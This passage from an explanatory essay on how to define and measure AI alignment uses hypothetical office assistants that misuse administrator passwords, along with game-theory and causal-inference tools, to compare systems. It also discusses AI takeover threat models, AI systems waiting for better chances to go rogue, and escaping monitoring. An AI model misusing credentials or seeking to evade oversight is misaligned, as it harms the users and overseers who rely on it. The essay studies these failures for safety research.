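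Most answers amount to a choice of weights. Let w(x) be the weight of input x, and m(x) the probability that the system responds to x with misaligned behaviour. The system's score is the sum of w(x) × m(x) over all inputs, where zero is perfect and higher is worse. The password is the only input on which either assistant misbehaves, so only its weight matters here. Asker is fifty times as likely as Doer to misuse a password it sees, so Asker scores worse if the password's weight for Asker is more than a fiftieth of its weight for Doer. Stricter answers use no weights and require m(x) to be zero on every input in some set.

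### Counting only the inputs a system meets

The simplest choice is to weight each input by its probability under the induced input distribution. The password then has a weight of 0 for Asker and 0.05 for Doer, and their scores are their rates from the office, 0 and 1 in 1,000. Practical alignment uses the same inputs but allows no misaligned response to any of them. Carlsmith still mostly uses "alignment" in this sense, explaining in a later comment that he means an AI doesn't in fact seek power in problematic ways, given the options it has.

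A response that a system never gives can't hurt anybody, and correcting it takes designers' time away from the responses the system does give. But counting only the inputs a system actually meets gives Asker the same score as its twin, which would ignore a password. If the designers adjusted both assistants to stop asking, only the twin would stay harmless.

A defender can correctly reply that the adjusted Asker is a new policy with new inputs and will get a new, worse score. But that score comes too late to help anyone decide whether to make the adjustment, so the reply is good enough only if nobody will ever change the assistant or its office.

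### Every possible input, and unlimited power

Full alignment avoids the problem by counting every physically possible input, whether or not the system meets it. Yudkowsky has proposed a still stronger standard, which the AI alignment website Arbital describes in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. Suppose an AI suddenly knew every fact and could directly bring about any outcome it chose. Under this standard, if it would then do harm, its designers should treat this as a bug, even if they never expect it to have such power.

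A fully aligned system can fail the omnipotence test. For example, an assistant might ignore every password because none would give it anything it wants, but remake the whole office to suit itself if it could do so at will. It never misbehaves, because no physically possible input gives it that power, but it fails the test because the test includes that power.

The argument for the test is that designers shouldn't make an AI's safety depend on their guesses about what it won't find out or can't do. Arbital's example is a rocket whose code would crash, and whose engines would explode, if four planets lined up. Engineers who found this would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly, even if no such alignment was due for a century. Asker's safety in the office depends on such a guess, that it won't come across the password.

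The test doesn't require an AI to use unlimited power well, which may seem an unreasonable thing to expect of anything. Carlsmith remarks in the same comments that many human personal assistants might disempower their employers in various distant cases. An AI can pass by noticing that something strange has happened, suspending itself and waiting for its programmers. For the same reason, Arbital recommends an AI that pauses by itself after gaining a new capability over one that relies on programmers to press a pause button in time. Similarly, a list of permitted plans is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it rules out any new option until somebody approves it. Barriers such as a cage that blocks radio signals are a backup in case the design fails.

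Carlsmith himself objects in his 2021 report that the test has no definite content. He doubts that there is a single "omnipotent Joe", let alone a single omnipotent Coca-Cola company. To know whether a system would stay aligned as it became more capable, he thinks we should name a particular process for improving it, such as a certain kind of retraining, and ask what would result. The same advice will be useful for counterfactual inputs.

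The rocket example is also more convincing for some systems than for others. Asker's response to the password points to a general fault, because it would probably misuse a key or a colleague's open session too. A system that goes wrong only in some bizarre situation may have no fault that matters in other situations.

### Probabilities fixed before deployment

In the comments under Arbital's page, a reader objects to requiring an AI to stay safe even if one of its parts became omniscient while the others didn't. He doesn't expect large gaps between the parts to go unnoticed, and he thinks people can say fairly precisely how large a gap would be acceptable. The reply is that the AI should be able to detect such a gap and then limit the stronger part or shut down. A further comment says the two sides differ because the objector had only claimed that the scenario was unlikely, not that it was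 safe.

If unlikely inputs should count for less, we can weight each input by how probable it seems before deployment, when the designers don't yet know where the system will work. Suppose the assistant will work in either the office we already know or a *careless office*, where the files contain no passwords but users paste a password into 1 request in 20, whatever the assistant does. Let q be the probability that the assistant ends up in the careless office.

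- Asker misuses a password in 1 episode in 20 in the careless office and never in the ordinary one, so its score is 0.05q.
- Doer sees a password in 1 episode in 20 in either office and misuses it 2% of the time, so its score is 0.001 whatever q is.

Asker is the better choice if q is below 2%, and Doer if q is above 2%. These weights also keep one kind of luck from affecting the verdict, since two identical copies of Doer get the same score even if only one goes on to misuse a password.

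The weakness is that q is a guess, and a small error in it can reverse the ranking. The designers will choose Asker if they put q at 1% and Doer if they put it at 3%, and they are unlikely to have the evidence to know which figure is closer. But designers who never think of the careless office are also guessing, because they are in effect setting q to zero.

### Small departures from the policy

Here the designers were uncertain about the office. They may also be uncertain whether Asker will always follow its policy. Game theorists, who study how people choose when the results depend on each other's choices, have long been interested in such departures. The actions that players actually take make up the *path of play*, and their plans for situations that never arise are plans *off the path*.

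A standard example is a company that threatens a price war against any newcomer to its market. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, uses a game of this type to explain why it matters what a player would do off the path. With invented numbers, suppose that:

- if the newcomer stays out, it earns 0 and the established company earns 10;
- if it enters and they share the market, each earns 4;
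- if it enters and there is a price war, the newcomer loses 1 and the established company earns 0.

If the newcomer believes the threat, it stays out, and the threat costs nothing because the company never has to carry it out. Neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, so the pair of plans is a *Nash equilibrium*. But the threat isn't credible, because if the newcomer did enter, the company would earn 4 by sharing and 0 by fighting.

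Reinhard Selten introduced perfect equilibrium in 1965 to rule out such plans for parts of a game that play never reaches. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) conceded that his definition hadn't removed all the difficulties and that calling it "perfect" had been premature. His new concept, now known as the trembling hand, gives every player a tiny chance of taking any available action by mistake. An equilibrium survives if it is a limit of equilibria of games with such mistakes as their probability shrinks to zero. If the newcomer enters by mistake with probability ε, planning a price war costs the company 4ε on average, so a rational company wouldn't plan one, however small ε is.

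The same device separates Asker from its twin. Suppose that every job without misuse earns 1, and that each assistant proceeds on an ambiguous request by mistake with probability δ. Asker then earns 1 − 0.05δ on average and the twin earns 1. The two were tied in the original office, but any chance of such a slip breaks the tie. The misuse that follows a slip is misaligned behaviour, but the slip itself isn't, since Asker's objectives didn't cause it.

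Comparing Asker with Doer requires a value for δ, the probability of a mistake, because Asker's rate of misuse is 0.05δ. At δ = 1%, that is 1 episode in 2,000, or half of Doer's rate. Asker becomes worse than Doer at about δ = 2%. (If Doer also asks by mistake with probability δ, its rate falls to 0.001 × (1 − δ), and the exact figure is 1.96%.) So the trembling hand can serve as a test that Asker fails at any δ above zero, or as a source of weights under which Asker can beat Doer, even though Asker misbehaves at a higher rate on the inputs it reaches by mistake than Doer does on the inputs it normally meets. Selten's purpose was nearer to a test, since he let the probability of mistakes shrink to zero and its exact value didn't matter.

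Game theorists also disagree about whose mistakes to consider. In the related concept of quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player allows for the other players' mistakes but not for her own. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find it odd for her to be so sure of herself when mistakes are at all possible. In the office, the equivalent would be to assume that Asker never slips but users sometimes do. Suppose a user who answers Asker's question pastes in the password by mistake with probability η. Asker's rate of misuse is then 0.1η, which is higher than Doer's when η is above 1%. Doer asks no questions, so this mistake can't affect it.

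It is also unclear what counts as one slip. We have treated opening the files as a single action. If Asker had to choose a folder, open it and confirm, and could slip independently at each step with probability 1%, it would reach the files by mistake on 1 ambiguous request in a million instead of 1 in 100. Asker's objectives would be the same, and only our description of its actions would have changed. Roger Myerson pointed out in 1978 that Selten's concept has a similar weakness, because adding an option that no sensible player would choose can change which equilibria survive. His remedy was to make a mistake much less likely the more it lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. This doesn't help with Asker, because proceeding doesn't lower its payoff.

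Slips can also last for different lengths of time. Asker might slip on each ambiguous request separately, or an update might have a 1% chance of permanently turning it into an assistant that proceeds. Both average 1 misuse in 2,000 episodes. But over a deployment of 100 episodes, the chance of at least one misuse is about 4.9% with separate slips and about 1% with a permanent change, because a permanent change concentrates almost all the misuse in a few deployments.

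### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Somebody has to know what Asker would do with a password before the answer can count, and observing Asker in the office won't show this. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) analyse players in a similar position. Each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens on the path of play but needn't be correct about anything else. If the same play repeats, no player sees evidence against her beliefs.

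An office manager's mistaken belief could go uncorrected in two ways. She might wrongly believe that Asker would ignore a password. Every week's records fit her belief, and she keeps Asker, which is harmless while it goes on asking. Or she might wrongly believe that Asker's twin would misuse a password, and so never give it one. She then never finds out that she is mistaken, and the office goes without the twin's help on any job that needs administrator access.

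Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs about off-path play "superstitions". They find the same kind of belief behind the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in data gathered under one government policy may not hold under another. The manager who trusts Asker makes the mistake Lucas warned about if she reads its clean record and then asks the designers to cut down its questions.

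It is easy to misjudge when such ignorance is harmless. Levine and Fudenberg claimed in a 1993 theorem that, under certain conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium always has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, in which nobody is mistaken about what the others would do. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gave a counterexample and proved an alternative theorem that replaces one of the conditions.

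### Inputs that make a seizure of power possible

These answers all leave out how much harm a response would do. We can include it by multiplying each term in the score by h(x), the damage that misbehaviour on input x would cause. Suppose misusing the office password causes 1 unit of damage, and in 1 episode in 10 million Doer also comes across credentials for a regional power grid. Misusing those causes a million units, and Doer would misuse them 2% of the time too. The office passwords contribute 0.001 to its score. The grid credentials contribute 0.0000001 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 0.002, which is twice as much, although they turn up half a million times less often. They are so rare that nobody would see Doer's response to them in ordinary testing.

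In his recent essays, Carlsmith separates dangerous inputs from safe ones instead of adding up damage. *Giving AIs safe motivations* defines an input as *dangerous* if it gives an AI a genuine option of successfully going rogue, for instance by escaping human control. He uses "input" more broadly than in his 2021 report, to cover the AI's whole situation, including its history and what it is able to do. Dangerous inputs need separate treatment because designers can't safely test on them. Designers have to train and test on safe inputs and get good behaviour on dangerous ones without ever having observed the AI there, and if the AI takes control, they don't get a second attempt.

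That difficulty can sometimes be overcome. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if his friend has never had it. He requires good behaviour only on the dangerous inputs that the AI will in fact be exposed to. As in the first answer, then, inputs that an AI never meets don't count, however dangerous they are.

Whether an input is dangerous also depends on which system receives it. An AI with a superhuman ability to manipulate people might be able to go rogue in almost any long conversation, while a weaker one could not do so in the same conversation. Training can include a chance to escape, and strong oversight can make deployment safe, so the distinction between safe and dangerous inputs doesn't match the one between training and deployment. As an AI becomes more capable, fewer inputs are safe enough to test it on.

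Good behaviour on a dangerous input is also weaker evidence than it seems. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one of Carlsmith's earlier essays, lists factors that would affect whether an AI attempts a takeover. The AI might refuse, for example, because it has inhibitions about the steps involved, is content with the alternative, or thinks the attempt would probably fail and dislikes the consequences. An AI that refuses for the last reason may make the attempt if its odds improve. Carlsmith also notes that a misaligned AI may turn down one opportunity because it expects a better one later.

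In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful about limiting the inputs that matter. They expect a superintelligent AI to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it is more intelligent and has more options. If they are right, such a system will meet the inputs that look remote today. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. Developers might raise an AI's capabilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, and then test it extensively at the new level. Or they might keep checking a random sample of its work, so that the AI couldn't tell the unchecked cases, which would be the dangerous ones, from those on which it was still being trained.

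They also disagree about how far an AI's motives may differ from the intended ones. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but diverges from it in some other cases. If honesty kept the AI from seizing power, replacing it with schmonesty makes the AI unsafe only if the concepts diverge on a dangerous input that the AI meets. This example is a good reason not to treat every failure on an unmet input like the fault in the rocket, though Carlsmith grants that the mismatch makes the AI harder to predict and that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives would be extremely dangerous.

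### The verdicts on Asker and Doer

The table assumes a 1% chance of the careless office in the third row and a 1% chance of a slip in the fourth. The fractions are rates of misuse per episode.

| Inputs that count | Asker | Doer |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the system meets | 0, so practically aligned | 1 in 1,000, so practically aligned only with luck |
| Every possible input (or the omnipotence test) | Fails | Fails |
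| All, weighted by probability before deployment | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Those within a small departure from the policy | 1 in 2,000 | Just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Those that make a seizure of power possible | Passes | Passes |

An omniscient Asker or Doer would know every password in the world, so both fail the omnipotence test. Both assistants pass in the last row only because an administrator password in an ordinary office doesn't give anyone the means to seize power. In an office that ran a power grid, Doer would fail, but Asker would still pass if we count only the dangerous inputs it meets.

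Asker misuses every password it sees, yet it never comes out worse than Doer in the table. That result depends on the 1% figures. If either were 5%, Asker would misuse a password in 1 episode in 400 and Doer would be clearly better. The answer that looks strictest is the least informative about these two, because both fail under it even though one is fifty times as likely as the other to misuse a password.

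### Luck and friendship

The same question arises when we judge people. In *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel describes a man who became an officer in a concentration camp but might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man leads a quiet life in Argentina but might have become such an officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. Nagel calls this luck in one's circumstances. He observes that we judge people for what they did, not for what they would have done in other circumstances, even though we also believe that nobody deserves blame for what they can't control. He doesn't think we can give up either idea.

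Asker resembles the emigrant, except that its own habit of asking questions keeps it away from the password. Such a habit can deserve credit, as when a gambler who knows his weakness stays out of casinos. But Asker is more like a gambler who happens to live far from any casino, because it asks questions to clarify requests, not to avoid passwords. If users began to write clearer requests that involved opening files, nothing would keep it away from the password.

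Nagel's puzzle is about blame, but the designers want to know what they can rely on, so Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) is closer to their problem. Pettit argues that some goods require good conduct across a range of possible situations as well as the actual one. If someone helps you only because it suits him today, that isn't friendship, because a friend would also have helped had it been less convenient. By analogy, Asker has behaved well, but its designers don't yet have an aligned assistant.

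Pettit doesn't extend the range to every possible situation, since someone who would let you down only under threat of torture can still be your friend. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in his comments between AIs that would kill us as soon as they had a decent chance and AIs that mean well but would disempower us in distant cases involving difficult trade-offs. He finds it odd to say that restraining the first kind would solve the alignment problem. Both kinds fail a standard that covers every possible input, and both might behave perfectly on the inputs they meet. They differ in how far the situation would have to depart from the actual one before they turned on us. Asker is one slip away from misusing a password, which is too small a departure to be reassuring.

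### Different from which system?

All this assumes that we know which alternative policies to imagine. In the same office, with the same users, other policies would lead to very different inputs:

- An assistant that proceeds like Doer finds files, some with passwords.
- An assistant that ignores its requests receives reminders and then complaints.
- An assistant that copies its replies to the whole company receives angry messages from people who never wrote to it.
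- An assistant that has passed the manager's staged test receives the real password with every job.

Asker might respond well to the reminders, the complaints and the angry messages, but it would misuse the passwords, so our verdict on it would depend on which assistant we had chosen to compare it with.

If we avoid choosing among them by counting every input that *some* policy would meet in this office, we come close to counting every possible input, and we are back to full alignment. An assistant that can write files and open them again can produce almost any text as a tool result, including forged orders from the director or instructions for making a weapon. The history would differ, since the assistant would have written the text itself, but the input would be the same.

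Counting only the policies most similar to Asker's requires a measure of similarity, and different measures give different answers. If we compare weights, changing a few of them may alter a model's behaviour everywhere, while a large change may alter almost nothing. If we compare behaviour, Asker and its twin act identically in the office but do opposite things with the password. Even a count of slips depends on how we divide up the actions, as the three-step version of opening a file showed.

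It is better to follow Carlsmith's advice about unlimited power and name the process that would bring the change about. Asker might slip, the designers might adjust it, a newer model might replace it, or the office might move it to another department. People can investigate each of these processes, and each has its own inputs. If the designers plan to halve Asker's questions next month, the relevant policy proceeds on half of its ambiguous requests. It would find the password in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 of its episodes, or 1 in 40, and misuse it every time. The twin's rate would still be zero. This is a good reason to choose the twin, and it doesn't depend on deciding how similar two policies are in general.

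This choice is less arbitrary because it follows from what people intend or expect to do with the system. The verdict still depends on their plans, so Asker could get a different one in an office that planned to use it differently. The verdict may also affect those plans, since a clean record gives users a reason to hand over more work and check less of it, which makes the change that would expose Asker more likely.

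People also overlook some of the ways a system might change. For an office assistant such as Asker, an oversight would probably lead to a few misused passwords, and the designers could correct the system afterwards. Where a single response could be impossible to undo, designers can't rely on correcting the system later, so they have reason to follow Arbital and count inputs that none of the changes on their list would bring.

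## Can two systems that meet different inputs be compared?

Asker and Doer can be ranked in opposite orders, with both rankings correct. Over 1,000 episodes in the office where they both work, Asker never misuses the administrator password and Doer misuses it once on average, so Asker does better. If testers instead give both assistants a staged job in which the password is already in the files, Asker misuses it every time and Doer misuses it 2% of the time, so Doer does better.

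The office record combines how often an assistant reaches the password with what it does with it. It doesn't show what Asker would do if something else brought it a password. The staged job shows only what each assistant does with the password, not that Asker's questions keep it away from passwords.

Doer is at least as well behaved as Asker on every input. Neither assistant misbehaves on routine or ambiguous requests, and Doer is less likely to misuse a password when it encounters one. Yet Doer misbehaves more over a whole episode, because its acceptable response to an ambiguous request leads to an input on which it sometimes fails. This can't happen with spam filters that sort a fixed stream of mail. If one filter is no more likely than another to get any given message wrong, it makes no more mistakes on average, whatever the mix of messages.

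Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Anthropic judged the model the best-aligned it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Tests that isolated the model's propensities showed a lower risk than for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The card compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder and more remote climbs. More capable models get harder work and less supervision, and their rare failures do more damage. The overall risk is Anthropic's judgement rather than a measured rate, and it includes the greater harm from each failure as well as the change in inputs.

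### Splitting the difference into steps

A result from reinforcement learning shows exactly how the office record and the responses to single inputs fit together. It is called the *performance difference lemma*, and most papers credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work of 1960. It concerns two policies, A and B, in the same environment. Count each misuse as a cost of 1, and let a *situation* be an input together with everything that came before it in the episode. Then define:

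- C(A): the average total cost of an episode under A.
- V_A(s): the average cost from situation s to the end of the episode, if A is in charge throughout.
- Q_A(s, y): the same average if the output in s is y and A is in charge only afterwards.
- d_B(s): the average number of times per episode that B meets situation s.

The lemma is:

C(B) − C(A) = the sum over all s of d_B(s) × [the average of Q_A(s, y) over B's outputs y, minus V_A(s)]

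Mandal's global gap uses this calculation. For each situation, it compares letting B respond once before A takes over with leaving A in charge, and weights the difference by how often B meets that situation.

The proof follows a hint in University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2026), a problem set on reinforcement learning:

1. Run B for one episode. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the situations it meets and c₁, c₂ and so on the costs.
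2. For each step t, take c_t + V_A(s_{t+1}) − V_A(s_t), and add these up. Every V_A after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so cancels. No cost remains after the last step, so the sum is the total cost of the run minus V_A(s₁).
3. Average over many runs. The average total cost is C(B). The average of V_A(s₁) is C(A), because the first input doesn't depend on which policy is running. The sum therefore averages C(B) − C(A).
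4. Now look at a single step. Given the situation and B's output y, the average of c_t + V_A(s_{t+1}) is Q_A(s_t, y). Each step therefore contributes Q_A(s_t, y) − V_A(s_t) on average, and grouping the steps by situation gives the formula.

To apply it, let A be Asker and B be Doer. Asker's expected misuse after an ambiguous request is 0, because it asks. If Doer proceeded and Asker then took over, the expected misuse would be 0.5, because Asker would find the password half the time and misuse it whenever it did. When the password is in front of the assistant, Asker's expected misuse is 1 and Doer's is 0.02.

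| Input that Doer meets | Times per episode | Change if Doer responds and Asker takes over | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous request | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Files without the password | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Files with the password | 0.05 | −0.98 | −0.049 |

The total is +0.001, which is Doer's rate minus Asker's.

We can also do the sum the other way round, going through Asker's inputs and letting Doer take over. After an ambiguous request, Doer's expected misuse is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Asking a question brings it down to 0, and Asker gets an ambiguous request in 1 episode in 10, so this contributes 0.1 × (−0.01) = −0.001. Nothing else contributes, and the total is again the true difference. But Asker's response to the password doesn't appear in the calculation, so Asker's twin, which would ignore the password, would have the same sum.

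The two calculations give the same total difference in harm, 0.001, but split it differently. In the first, Doer's habit of proceeding adds 0.05 and its restraint with passwords removes 0.049. In the second, the habit of proceeding accounts for the whole difference. There is no single correct split, because the amount of harm attributed to proceeding depends on which assistant the designers imagine handling the rest of the job.

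### Keeping the inputs and swapping the actions

A comparison can easily go wrong by combining one system's inputs with the other's actions. Suppose the designers have only Asker's records and want to predict what would happen if Doer replaced it. They go through Asker's inputs, let Doer respond once to each and then let Asker take over. An ambiguous request contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the predicted misuse rate. The password contributes nothing, because Asker never meets it. They would predict 1 misuse in 20 episodes, fifty times the true rate, because the calculation includes the harm from proceeding but leaves out Doer's restraint. If they instead replayed Asker's inputs through Doer and counted misuses, they would underestimate the rate and predict none.

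Kakade and Langford call the average corresponding to the first mistake the *policy advantage*, and describe the underlying problem as a "measure mismatch". Like Mandal's local gap, the policy advantage weights the new policy's actions by how often the old policy meets each input. This gives nearly the right answer for a small change. Suppose that at every step the assistant uses Doer's policy with probability α and Asker's otherwise. It then proceeds on a share α of ambiguous requests and misuses the password with probability 1 − 0.98α, so its true rate is 0.05α(1 − 0.98α). The prediction from Asker's inputs is 0.05α, which is close to the true rate when α is small.

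| α | Predicted rate of misuse | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.000495 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.0128 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.001 |

At 1% the prediction is almost exact, because the assistant seldom reaches a new input and, when it does, usually responds as Asker would.

Kakade and Langford based a training method on this. Their *conservative policy iteration* mixes a small share of a new policy into the current one. The share is chosen so that performance is sure to improve, and it can be very small. With rewards from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy advantage of 0.1 on a scale where the best possible performance is 1, their formula allows a share of 1 in 400 and guarantees an improvement of at least 0.00125. This is a worst-case guarantee, and larger steps may also work, but it suggests how little one can safely conclude about a very different system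 from the inputs of the current one.

### Failure rates per risky input

Another way to compare the assistants is to divide the number of misuses by the number of passwords seen, which gives failures per risky input instead of per episode. This rate is 2% for Doer but undefined for Asker, which saw no passwords. When both systems meet the risky input, the rate is defined but can be badly misleading.

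Suppose Doer's 2% is an average over two kinds of job. In 1,000 episodes, Doer gets 100 ambiguous requests. Eighty are for ordinary jobs, where a password is no use and Doer always ignores it. Twenty are for jobs that need administrator access, where Doer misuses 1 in 10 of the passwords it finds. Doer finds a password in half of the jobs of each kind, so it finds 40 on ordinary jobs and 10 on administrator jobs, and misuses one of the 50.

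Suppose a cautious version of Doer asks a question before every ordinary job and before the half of administrator jobs that come from new colleagues. Once it sees a password, it behaves exactly as Doer does. In 1,000 episodes, it finds 5 passwords, all on administrator jobs, and misuses an average of 0.5 passwords.

| Per 1,000 episodes | Doer | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords seen | 50 | 5 |
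| Misuses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Misuses per password seen | 2% | 10% |

The cautious version does half the harm but has five times the failure rate, even though both versions respond to any given password in the same way. Its failure rate is higher because its questions remove the easy cases from the count and leave the hard ones.

Whether a system meets a risky input depends partly on the system itself. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment affects whether patients survive long enough for a doctor to measure something. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule that adjusting for the observed value of something that happens after treatment does not give a valid causal comparison, unless that value is as good as random given the treatment and the patient's characteristics. They trace this rule to Rosenbaum (1984).

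VUMC's *Principal Stratification* (2018), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a trial of 336 intensive care patients on ventilators. Doctors interrupted the sedation of half of them to let them wake up. Of these patients, 58% lived, compared with 39% of those on standard care. If the treatment killed nobody whom standard care would have saved, then 19 of every 58 treated survivors, about a third, would have died under standard care. These patients may well have been sicker than the other survivors, so comparing thinking and memory between the two groups of survivors could make the treatment seem harmful even if it damaged nobody's mind.

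The remedy in Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, is to group patients by what would have happened to them under *both* treatments. For survival there are four such groups, or *principal strata*:

- those who would live either way;
- those whom only the new treatment would save;
- those whom only standard care would save;
- those who would die either way.

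The treatment a patient receives can't change which stratum the patient is in, so patients in the same stratum are comparable across treatments, and any difference in their outcomes is an effect of the treatment. For example, quality of life is compared only among patients who would have lived whichever treatment they received.

We can group the office episodes the same way. Out of 1,000 episodes, both Doer and the cautious version would find a password in 5, only Doer would in 45, only the cautious version would in none, and neither would in 950. In the 5 shared episodes, each misuses the password 10% of the time, so their conduct doesn't differ. The difference in harm comes from the other 45, in which Doer misuses a password half a time on average and the cautious version never sees one. Comparing the two only on the shared episodes leaves out that harm.

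The shared stratum is empty for Asker and Doer because Asker never finds a password. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discusses trials of a drug's effect on quality of life in which some patients die before anyone can measure it. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* explains that the outcome for these patients is undefined rather than merely unmeasured. Asker's case is different, because its policy does include a response to the password, and testers can find out what it is by staging the situation. But the staged situation has to include either something Asker would never have done, such as opening the files without asking, or a password that arrives by a different route.

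*Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites Stensrud and Dukes's objection to principal strata, that nobody can observe a patient's stratum when deciding on the treatment, and adds that researchers can identify the strata only under strong assumptions. Each patient gets one treatment, so nobody sees the outcome under the other. This is less of an obstacle with software, because testers can run both assistants in the same simulated office with the same files and requests, and see directly which episodes belong to which stratum. In a live office the objection still holds, because only one assistant does each job.

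### Reweighting one system's records

The designers often have long records of one system and want to know how another would do, without running it. The standard method is *importance weighting*, which weights each recorded episode by the probability of its outputs under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce therefore count more. In Ryabko and Hutter's formula for the probability of a history, the environment's factors are the same for both policies. They cancel in the division, so the designers don't need to know how the office works.

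Suppose the designers have Doer's records and are considering the adjusted Asker, which always proceeds and misuses every password it finds. Doer misuses only 2% of the passwords it finds, so each episode in which it misused one gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. Doer misuses a password in 1 episode in 1,000, so the weighted rate is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, which is the adjusted Asker's true rate. The designers have learned this rate without giving the adjusted Asker access to any passwords.

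The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one set of records, because it depends on a handful of episodes with large weights. In 1,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that Doer never misuses a password, which gives an estimate of 0. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one misuse, which gives 5%, and an 18% chance of two, which gives 10%.

Longer jobs make this much worse, because the weights multiply. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the new policy takes a certain action 90% of the time and the old one takes it half the time. The new policy takes that action at all 20 steps in 12% of its runs. The old policy does so about once in a million runs, and each such run gets a weight of about 127,000. Kakade and Langford give an extreme case, a chain of 50 situations in which random actions are more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. A policy that acts at random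 would need about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. They point out that records from a policy that reaches the goal quickly wouldn't help, because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

Importance weighting requires *overlap*, meaning the policy that supplied the data must have some chance of meeting every input that the new policy meets. Doer's records satisfy this for the adjusted Asker. Asker's records don't satisfy it for Doer, because Doer's response to an ambiguous request has a probability of 1 under its own policy and 0 under Asker's, so the weight is undefined. Asker's records can't show what happens after that response, however many episodes they contain.

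The calculation still gives a number, but relying on it would be dangerous. Asker's routine episodes get a weight of 1, and its ambiguous ones get a weight of 0 because Doer would never have asked. The estimated rate of misuse is therefore 0. The weights average 0.9 when they should average 1, which is a warning sign. The missing 0.1 is the share of Doer's episodes that Asker's records can't represent. Doer might misuse a password in none of those episodes or in all of them, so the designers can conclude from the records only that Doer's rate is between 0 and 1 in 10.

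Training can also destroy overlap that existed at the start. In a small example from Kakade and Langford with two situations, a learner initially spends 20% of its time in the situation it needs to learn about to improve. Early training makes it better at staying in the other situation. The share of time it spends in the first falls as low as 1 in 10 million, and its progress stalls for a very long time.

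Kakade and Langford get around this by starting training from situations the trainers choose instead of the usual starting point. They prove a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, and this limit is proportional to the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a situation to how often training does. If the best policy in the office proceeded on ambiguous requests, it would see the password in 1 episode in 20. Asker never sees the password, so training on its own inputs would give a ratio of 0.05 to 0. Starting a few practice episodes with the files already open makes the ratio finite. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing the starting situations using prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go.

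### Measuring only the difference

Asker and Doer do the same thing with routine requests, so 90% of their episodes don't show which is better. Measuring each system's total cost may therefore be wasteful if the aim is only to choose between them. In *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) found that estimating only the differences between policies is enough in *contextual bandits*, which are problems like the spam filter's, but not in general when responses affect later inputs.

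In the counterexample, two policies start in the same situation and take the same first action. That action leads to a common situation most of the time, to one rare situation with probability 2ε and to another with probability ε. The policies behave identically in the common situation. They act differently in the rare situations, where the first policy earns a reward of 1 only in the likelier one and the second earns 1 only in the less likely one. The first policy therefore earns 2ε on average and the second earns ε.

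To choose between the policies, we need to know which rare situation comes up more often. That depends on the first action, which the policies share, so we can't learn it by looking only at where they differ. A measure of difficulty based only on the differences stays below 15 however small ε is. But Narang and colleagues prove that any method that picks the right policy with 95% confidence needs more than 200 episodes on average when ε is 1%, and more than 2,000 when ε is 0.1%.

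Narang and colleagues also show that it is *almost* enough to estimate differences. Their algorithm chooses a reference policy, runs it to learn which situations it gets into, and then estimates only how each of the other policies departs from it. In the example, the main terms of the guarantee grow in proportion to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the best earlier method. The guarantee also contains a remainder that can grow in proportion to 1/ε^(5/3), so the proven saving is smaller than the main terms suggest. Narang and colleagues don't claim that the remainder is necessary. They concede that the algorithm would take too much computation for most practical uses, because it goes through every candidate policy one by one. It also assumes a limited list of situations, and no such list exists for a language model whose output depends on the whole conversation.

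A reference policy still helps compare the two assistants. If Doer has worked in the office for a year, its records show how often ambiguous requests arrive and how often the files contain a password. To compare Asker with it, the designers only need to find out what happens after Asker's questions. If Asker is the reference, someone also has to run an assistant that proceeds, to find out what happens when it does. The algorithm collects this data by exploring, so it creates the overlap that importance weighting requires existing records to have.

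### Comparisons that hold

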